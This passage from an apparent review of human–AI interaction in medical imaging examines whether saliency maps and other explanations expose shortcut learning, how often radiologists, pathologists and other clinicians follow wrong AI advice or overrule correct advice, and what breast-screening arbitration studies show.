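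The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would). Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't, the median rating for a model that depended on a shortcut was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the group using concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

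Nobody needs special training to know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain these results. The participants had to guess what to look for, and so do specialists. A radiologist can guess better, though, because she knows what hospitals add to their images and why.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the evidence, but in a form people cannot see. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that depended on it and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of shapes. They trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On one set of pictures, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time with saliency maps, even for unrelated shapes in pictures without the shortcut. On the other set, it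 was right 72% to 83% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%.

Cardozo and colleagues judged that the maps for those unrelated shapes showed nothing a person would obviously notice. This weakens the claim that explanations carry no information about unknown shortcuts. But to build the classifier, the team needed many models that they already knew depended on the same shortcut. A hospital that has not discovered its model's shortcut has no such examples.

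### Clinicians and a model biased on purpose

US regulators have encouraged developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it. In a randomised trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this protects patients. They showed 457 clinicians in 13 US states short case histories of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure.

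Every clinician began with two cases without AI. In six more cases, they also saw a model's output, and were randomly assigned to see it either alone (231 people) or with saliency maps (226 people). Three of the six outputs came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

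Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The Hospitalist explains that accuracy here means the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The models changed it as follows:

| Model | Saliency maps | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
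| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw the maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may have had no effect, done slight harm, or prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy. Clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

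Doctors know that pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, yet maps that highlighted bones did not stop them from following the model. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, and a coloured patch over the ribs does not make it clear that the model is using the patient's age. A clinician who realised the model was using age might still have found that reasonable, since pneumonia is more common in old age. The main outcome was also the diagnosis, so it cannot show whether a clinician noticed the strange map and followed the model anyway.

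The participants were hospitalists (doctors who care for patients on hospital wards), nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They all use chest X-rays but, unlike radiologists, don't specialize in interpreting images. The trial is good evidence that maps do not reliably protect the people who would often use such a model, but it can't tell us much about whether deep knowledge of X-rays helps or misleads.

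Neurosurgeons gained little from saliency maps in a study described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The 35 participants read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the second gain could easily be due to chance. Because the model was helpful, the study does not show whether neurosurgeons would have caught a biased one.

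### Dermatologists who named what had changed

Specialists did uncover suspicious features in an audit of five skin-cancer classifiers. They first described what they saw, and the models were judged only later. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined two phone apps, two academic classifiers and an imitation of the model that won a 2020 melanoma-detection competition. The classifiers' task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it.

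For the audit, an image generator made two counterfactual versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. A generator may also change features that don't affect the classifier's output, an objection that Kelly and colleagues raise against such methods. To reduce this problem, the team modified an existing method so that training pushed the generator to change only what did affect the output. They then discarded pairs that had visible defects or failed to produce opposite labels. This left 192 photographs, each with a pair of altered versions for each of the five classifiers.

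Two dermatologists studied the pairs separately, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They first said which picture looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of options for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. The team then profiled each classifier by counting how often each difference appeared and which answer it went with.

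All five classifiers responded to signs that dermatologists use. The most common difference was darker pigment in the growth, which almost always went with "malignant". But the dermatologists also noted changes in the surrounding skin, such as its pinkness, hair and depth of grooves. A pinker picture pushed one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant". In some pairs, the skin around the growth was darker in the malignant version, most noticeably for a classifier that had learned only from images of light skin. The classifier may be responding to skin tone or to lighting, but the counterfactual images do not show which.

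A direct test supported the finding about pinkness. The team shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images by computer, and the classifiers' outputs moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' notes. A pink tint can come from the lighting or the camera, so an app could give different answers about the same mole in different rooms. Most of the other features have not been tested this way, because the researchers had no reliable way to change them one at a time.

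A saliency map would probably have missed much of this. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, says that a map of regions cannot capture the important features in skin images because they overlap and differ in texture and tone. The dermatologists' task also differed, as well as the format of the explanation. They reported what had changed before they knew which answer the change favoured, and did not have to decide whether a classifier's reasoning was sound, so they had less chance to approve of a sign because it was familiar.

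When the experts judged by overall impression which picture looked more like melanoma, they agreed most often with Scanoma, one of the phone apps. Ranking the classifiers by agreement with experts would therefore have put Scanoma first, although others were more accurate.

Expert knowledge also influenced which features looked suspicious. DeGrave and colleagues found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use brown spots or hair on the surrounding skin to recognise melanoma. But brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the growth is. The counterfactual images show that a classifier responds to these features, but an outcome check is needed to tell whether they are valid.

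The method also depends on what reviewers can notice and put into words. A dermatologist has names for hair, pinkness and skin grooves. But if a classifier responds to a faint pattern in the pixels, she may see no difference between the two pictures, or be unable to describe the one she sees, and the results will omit the pattern. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases could hide features unique to AI. Since nobody had planted known shortcuts in these classifiers, we can't count how many the two dermatologists missed.

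## How often do experts follow a model that is wrong, and does experience protect them?

A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch a model's mistakes needs to know how many they will catch. Researchers measure this by showing reviewers wrong answers, either the model's own errors or answers the researchers have altered, and recording how the reviewers respond.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

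In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 ratings wrong.

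When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% to 82% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced group 24.8% and the very experienced group 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong.

These gaps probably overstate the harm. They are differences between scores on mammograms with correct advice and scores on mammograms with wrong advice, and the trade magazine *Diagnostic Imaging* notes that the team did not compare either with reading without AI. Correct advice may have raised the first set of scores, and the mammograms with wrong advice may have been harder to rate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the AI product was simulated,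 that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

A later experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane and published in *European Radiology*, used a real model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers shifted 30% of the model's ratings by one category, so that the wrong ratings were still believable.

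For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the model's wrong rating before giving their own, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the other half, they gave a rating before seeing the model's, and they switched from a correct rating to the model's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The second figure is better evidence that the advice caused the error, because the radiologists had already found the right answer in those readings. In the first half, some might have chosen the same wrong category without any advice.

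The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong advice in 41.7% of the cases where they saw it first, and the two most experienced did so in 30.0%. That is a difference of seven readings out of 60. With only two people in each group, one unusually trusting reader could account for it.

### Cancers that the model did not mark

A model can also mislead by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme as they examined 60 mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, they examined the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas.

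The test included 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark. Readers detected a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. They had already seen the images once when they read them with AI, which should have made the cancers easier to find, so the order of the sessions is unlikely to explain the drop.

Less thorough searching is probably only part of the explanation. On the cancers the system missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.47 points per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a drop of about 6%. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the system hadn't marked it, much as some radiologists looked directly at the gorilla and still missed it.

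Yet the same readers did better with AI on 14 mammograms that showed no cancer but had been marked by the system. They correctly cleared 21% of these without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the system placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged it as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, although having seen the case before could also have helped.

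An experienced reader can examine a false mark and reject it. But when the system misses a cancer, it produces no mark or explanation to review, so a hospital cannot count on explanations to expose the error.

### False alarms that specialists recognised

In one study, the most experienced radiologists were not misled. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans. Commercial software had marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on the scans, and ten scans had at least one false alarm. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, so the study has the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

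To encourage trust in the software, the team first showed the radiologists five examples in which it was right, and then required them to look at its marks before examining the original scan. The table shows how often they rated a falsely marked artery as certainly normal.

| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a year or less of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
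| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With AI, the residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, compared with nine without it. The neuroradiologists recommended six, down from eight. The small changes in the two senior groups could be due to chance.

The software had mistaken vessel loops, small arteries and funnel-shaped widenings at the start of a branch for aneurysms. Neuroradiologists spend years learning to distinguish such normal anatomy from disease, so the errors fell within their expertise. Trusting the software also helped the residents, who found all the aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it.

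The study had three readers in each group, too few to establish that neuroradiologists are immune to false alarms. Two senior neuroradiologists also set the correct answers, and the team could check only one scan against digital subtraction angiography, the definitive test. The answer key may therefore include errors that neuroradiologists tend to share.

### Moving halfway towards a wrong answer

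Reviewers can be misled even when they don't trust the model more than themselves. Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests can fail when there are too few tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with help from a real model. The screen showed the model's estimate, the cells it had detected and typical examples as an explanation.

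An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right at first changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. The chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct judgment must be higher than 7%, because the 560 include cases where the model was right or the expert was wrong from the start. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice, since people who estimate the same image twice often give different numbers, and no group repeated the task unaided.

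On average, the experts moved about halfway from their first estimate towards the model's. Suppose the true figure is 30% and a pathologist's first estimate is also 30%. If she then sees the model's estimate of 15% and gives it as much weight as her own, she might settle on 22%, which is wrong and below the threshold.

Compromising like this is often sensible, and the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0 with the model's help. But at the 25% threshold, the advice led experts to change more answers from right to wrong (38) than from wrong to right (29).

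Experts with more experience relied on the model less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). The most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, though only two participants had less than five years' experience. A ten-second time limit raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. It did not increase the number of overturned answers, but those answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the limit.

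### Do explanations make wrong advice easier to resist?

In Pesapane's experiment, the radiologists read the mammograms a third time with Grad-CAM heat maps next to the model's ratings. This time they followed the altered ratings in 17.8% of the cases where they saw the rating first, down from 36.1%. The rate at which they abandoned a correct rating fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. The least experienced radiologists improved most, but the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

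This result looks much better than that of the JAMA trial, in which heat maps gave clinicians no clear protection from biased models. But the heat maps always came in the last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also created the errors by changing the model's rating. If the map still came from the unaltered model, it may have fitted the original rating better than the new one, which could have made the errors easier to notice. When a model makes its own mistake, the map shows what led to the mistake and may not look out of place. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and advises trainees to treat the map as a prompt to look again.

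Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four formats. Participants saw a model's diagnosis and confidence alone, or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images or a written rationale. GPT-4V, a separate model that accepts images and text, wrote the rationales to support whatever the classifier had predicted, so they could be plausible without reflecting how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

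In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the classifier was wrong on two of them. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
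| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the classifier was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as you would expect if they made people more willing to follow the advice without helping them judge it. The rationales rarely cited signs that weren't there. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the rationale cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too, and a person without training would have trouble knowing how much weight to give it.

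In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians used their training to resist the errors.

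However, the physicians would have made few correct diagnoses on their own, so the classifier's errors could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who switched from one wrong disease to the classifier's wrong disease would be no less accurate. The physicians were also not dermatologists and had practiced for only six years on average. Dermatologists would start with more correct diagnoses that bad advice could overturn, but they would also have better reasons to keep them.

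To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the team gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. On one measure, the share of people who never answered correctly when the classifier was wrong, students were about seven percentage points higher after statistical adjustment. This measure partly reflects knowledge, because it also counts students who ignored the classifier but did not recognise the disease. The physicians' resistance also had limits, since more of them deferred to the AI when they saw a written rationale before making their own diagnosis.

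In *Fool Me Once?*, written explanations also caused over-reliance among doctors and medical students. The 85 participants had some training in reading chest X-rays, and the study was aimed at people who were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, and with a heat map, a written explanation or both for the rest. Adding a heat map to the written explanation reduced the over-reliance. The map may have given participants a way to check the text, for instance when the text described one part of the lung and the map highlighted another.

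Three radiologists also rated how factually accurate each explanation was. When the diagnosis was wrong, accurate explanations could do more harm than inaccurate ones. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants were more likely to agree with the diagnosis when they saw its highly rated explanation than when they saw none. In another, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and a poor explanation helped participants notice the error.

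A careful reviewer might check each statement in a rationale against the X-ray, find the cloudy area exactly where the text places it, and still approve a wrong diagnosis. Several diseases can cause a cloudy area, so to catch the error she has to ask what else would produce the same signs.

### Faulty advice from language models

Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in one group's suggestions for three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The course did not prevent the harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced it.

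Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A course about the weaknesses of AI might therefore do little to reduce this deference.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | Task | Wrong advice | Effect of experience |
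|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Rate mammograms | 12 of 40 ratings | Least experienced 19.8% correct, most experienced 45.5% |
| Pesapane's study, in AuntMinnieEurope | 6 breast radiologists | Rate mammograms | 30% of ratings, shifted by one category | Least experienced followed 41.7%, most experienced 30.0% |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | Find breast cancer | 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms in 60 cases | Large loss on missed cancers despite a median of 14 years' experience |
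| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | Find brain aneurysms | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Residents misled, neuroradiologists not |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Estimate share of tumour cells | The model's own errors | Reliance fell as experience rose |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people, 153 physicians, 320 students | Diagnose skin conditions | About 2 or 3 of 12 cases | Lay people lost 15 to 21 points, physicians almost none |
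| *Fool Me Once?* | 85 doctors and students | Judge chest X-ray findings | 30% of cases | Aimed at people who were not radiologists |

In studies that compared levels of experience, more experienced people generally resisted wrong advice better. It is hard to say how much better, because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating, whether or not it matched the advice, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct judgment.

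Wrong advice can look harmless when a task is either easy or very hard for the reviewer. The neuroradiologists in Kim's study could judge the vessels well without help, so they had good reason to ignore a false mark. Xu's study tested primary care physicians who had little accuracy to lose because they were usually wrong without help. Wrong advice probably does the most damage when reviewers can often find the right answer but are not sure of it. Rating a mammogram on a scale with neighbouring categories may be such a task.

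The error rate matters too, but its effect is harder to predict. Planting many errors in an experiment leads to more bad decisions, but it also gives participants more chances to notice that the model is unreliable. In a hospital where the model is nearly always right, reviewers might be more likely to accept any particular mistake.

Reviewers may also get more practice with some errors than with others. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose software scans 1,000 people, detects 19 of the 20 aneurysms and raises a false alarm in 10% of the 980 people without one. A neuroradiologist would see 98 people with false alarms and only 19 with correct marks, and would soon get used to rejecting marks. The one missed aneurysm would give her almost no practice at noticing a missing mark, and she might not learn of it for years. The software's figures are invented, but an imbalance like this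 could help explain why Kim's specialists withstood false alarms while the experienced readers in Taib's study missed cancers that had no mark.

Effort and legal risk can also affect whether people reject a model's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Two radiologists in Kim's study said that, because of the legal risk, they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for an aneurysm the model had marked, even if they doubted it. Experience would not remove that pressure, and an experiment without real patients may not reproduce it.

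Whether a wrong answer is plausible within the field may matter most. Neuroradiologists knew the normal vessels that the software had mistaken for aneurysms, so the advice conflicted with something specific they had learned. A mammogram rating that is off by one category doesn't conflict with such specific knowledge, since another competent radiologist might have given it. This would explain why experience offered full protection in one study and only partial protection in the others, but none of these experiments tested it directly. A direct test would give the same specialists two kinds of wrong advice on equally difficult cases, one that contradicts what they learned in training and one that seems plausible because of it. If this explanation is right, experience would help much more with the first kind.

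## How often do experts overrule a model that is right?

A doctor who has learned to resist a model's wrong advice may also resist its right advice. Hospitals seldom find out when this happens. If a radiologist dismisses a correct warning, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and a cancer that appears two years later may never be traced back to the warning. Breast screening is an exception because programmes record each reader's decision and can compare it with later diagnoses.

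### How a screening programme decides whom to recall

The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. As in Norway, two readers judge each mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, one or more readers decide in arbitration, the equivalent of Norway's consensus discussion. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

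When an AI system replaces the second reader, the arbitrators see what it marked and either recall the woman or overrule the AI. Their decisions to overrule it can be checked against later diagnoses. A dismissed flag may turn out to have been an interval cancer or a cancer found at the next screening round.

Follow-up has to continue past the next screening round, or a correct flag on a slow-growing tumour counts as a false alarm. A study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) suggests that longer follow-up might show that some AI recalls that first looked like false positives were correct.

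### Overruled flags and later cancers

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. After exclusions, mostly of mammograms that the AI was not designed to read, 45,602 remained. The first two readings were the original human ones in one arm of the study, while Google's AI replaced the second human reader in the other.

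Twenty-two accredited readers, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. They first looked at the new mammogram and any earlier ones. For cases in the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The boxes were the AI's only explanation, with no score or description of what it had found. Because the women had been screened years before, the readers' vetoes could not affect who was later diagnosed.

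In total, 723 of the women had cancer. The table shows the percentage of them that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the percentage that the pair then recalled. The last row shows the specificity, the percentage of women without cancer who were not recalled.

| | Women | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
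| Cancer found at that screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged more than twice as many of the interval and next-round cancers as the human arm, but it lost most of that advantage afterward. Overall, it performed about as well as the human arm and needed roughly 40% less reading time, but it did not detect cancers noticeably earlier.

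The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. Some of the decisions to overrule the AI were reasonable. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who saw healthy tissue inside the box was right. In 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas. The last four had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

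The same readers correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, so about one in 26 of their decisions to overrule it was wrong. That error rate is low mostly because few of the flagged women had cancer. A better test is whether the readers overruled the AI less often when the woman did have cancer.

The pairs of readers overruled the AI about as often when it flagged a cancer that doctors had not yet found as when it flagged a woman without cancer. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the AI flagged about 105 of the 371 women with an interval or next-round cancer, and the pairs overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%. It also flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the pairs overruled 74% of those flags. A veto therefore gave almost no information about which of these women would later have a diagnosis. The readers overruled only about 4% of the AI's flags for cancers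 found at the original screening, but radiologists had already spotted those cancers once, so they were bound to be easier to see.

### Recalls avoided and cancers given up

Arbitration is supposed to spare healthy women unnecessary tests, so the extra cancers it misses have to be weighed against the recalls it prevents. In the AI arm, it raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which is about 3,860 fewer recalls among 44,879 women without cancer. It also lowered sensitivity, the percentage of all 723 cancers that were recalled, from 65.4% to 49.2%, which is about 117 cancers. The pairs had overruled the AI on 93 of these, and only the first human reader had flagged the other 24. Arbitration therefore prevented about 33 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer it missed.

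In the human arm, the vetoes avoided about 2,330 recalls but led to 56 missed cancers, or about 42 recalls avoided per cancer missed. When one of the readers was an AI, the vetoes led to somewhat more missed cancers per recall avoided.

A screening programme could reasonably accept either rate. Without arbitration, the AI arm would have recalled 12.7% of all women instead of 3.9%, so clinics would have had to examine more than three times as many. About one in five women the pairs recalled had cancer, compared with one in 34 of those they dismissed. A recall can fail to find the cancer, especially if the AI marked the wrong place. If recalling the 36 women with misplaced marks would have found nothing, arbitration missed about 81 cancers that recalls would have found, and avoided about 48 recalls for each.

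Doctors eventually diagnosed all of these cancers, so missing one here means losing a chance to find it earlier. How much earlier detection would have helped depends on the tumour. Interval cancers tend to have less favourable features under the microscope than cancers found at screening, according to *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*.

An abstract in *Research Presentation Session*, from a meeting of the European Society of Radiology, describes an AI system that re-examined the previous year's scans of 400 women with screen-detected cancer. It located the cancer in 158 of them. By the time of diagnosis, 126 of the 158 cancers were invasive, and 12 of those had reached the lymph nodes. Treatment a year earlier might have prevented some of that spread, but the scans cannot show when it happened.

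The best evidence from practice comes from a Swedish trial of 105,915 women, summarised in epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). With AI support, 1.55 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, compared with 1.76 with standard double reading. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers, but these results do not show whether AI support helped anyone live longer.

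### Flags from a machine and flags from a colleague

Warren's readers worked with old records, whereas arbitrators in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, made real recall decisions. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an analysis of those discussions that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2025. The last column below is the product of the first two results.

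| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist flagged them as when only the AI did, but found half as many cancers per flag. It was most likely to recall women whom both radiologists flagged and the AI did not. It recalled more than half of these women, but 39 out of 40 of those recalled did not have cancer. The panel seems to have overestimated how strongly the radiologists' agreement indicated cancer in these cases.

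These figures give the cancer rate only among women who were recalled, so they don't establish whether the panel dismissed many real cancers that only the AI had flagged. For example, if the AI alone flags 1,000 women, the panel recalls 46 of them and finds 10 cancers. The 4.6% and 22% would be the same whether the panel missed no cancers among the other 954 women or missed 30, which would be three-quarters of the cancers in the group.

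The high cancer rate among recalled women also doesn't prove that the panel was too strict with the AI. If the AI mostly flagged obvious cancers and clear false alarms, while the radiologists flagged many more borderline cases, a panel could apply one standard to everyone and still get this pattern. Dembrower and colleagues planned to count the interval cancers once enough time had passed, which would show how many cancers the panel had dismissed.

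The GEMINI study in north-east Scotland has the same gap. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI system run alongside ordinary double reading for 10,889 women. The readers could not see its output. If the AI recommended recalling a woman the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers looked at the areas it had marked.

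Senior readers reviewed 1,345 AI flags. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,290 flags. Ordinary screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review added about 10%. Readers in ordinary arbitration had decided not to recall four of the 11 women, but the senior readers recalled them after the AI flagged them.

The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on most of the extra reviews (848 cases). They recalled seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. The flags may have been obviously false, or the readers may have been too hasty. Three-year follow-up isn't available yet, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women had a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged.

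### Is ignoring good advice worse than following bad advice?

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) directly compares two errors, rejecting correct AI advice and accepting wrong advice. In the study, since published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 125 participants looked for bleeding on 50 CT scans of the head. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer plus annotations on the scan. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the AI's advice was right 80% of the time, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026).

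Ignoring correct advice reduced performance more than following incorrect advice did. Ignoring correct advice was also associated with high uncertainty, so experts' confidence does not seem to have been the main cause. Annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice. With correct, annotated advice, their odds of a right answer were 1.84 times as high as without AI.

However, the comparison depends on how often the AI was right. A participant who received advice on 50 scans had 40 chances to ignore a correct answer and only ten to follow a wrong one. Suppose she ignores 10% of the correct answers and follows 30% of the wrong ones. She then makes four errors by ignoring correct answers and three by following wrong ones, even though she is three times as likely to follow a given wrong answer as to ignore a given correct one. At the same rates, ignoring correct answers would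 account for a larger share of her errors if the AI were right on 95% of scans, but following wrong answers would account for most of them if it were right on 60%. The finding describes the total effect of each kind of error at one level of accuracy, and does not show that doctors are stubborn by nature.

*Calibrating Reliance* reached a similar result with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. They failed to use good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and those failures did more damage. The AI improved their average accuracy by only two percentage points.

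### Why do readers overrule correct flags?

Distrust is the explanation that gets the most attention. Grimm (2025) titled his editorial on the Swedish analysis *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. An economics experiment, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), offers some support. It found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. In Warren's study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

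But a French experiment suggests that distrust of machines is not the main cause. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each case came with marks from a first reader, either an AI or a human radiologist. The team randomized whether the second reader was told which.

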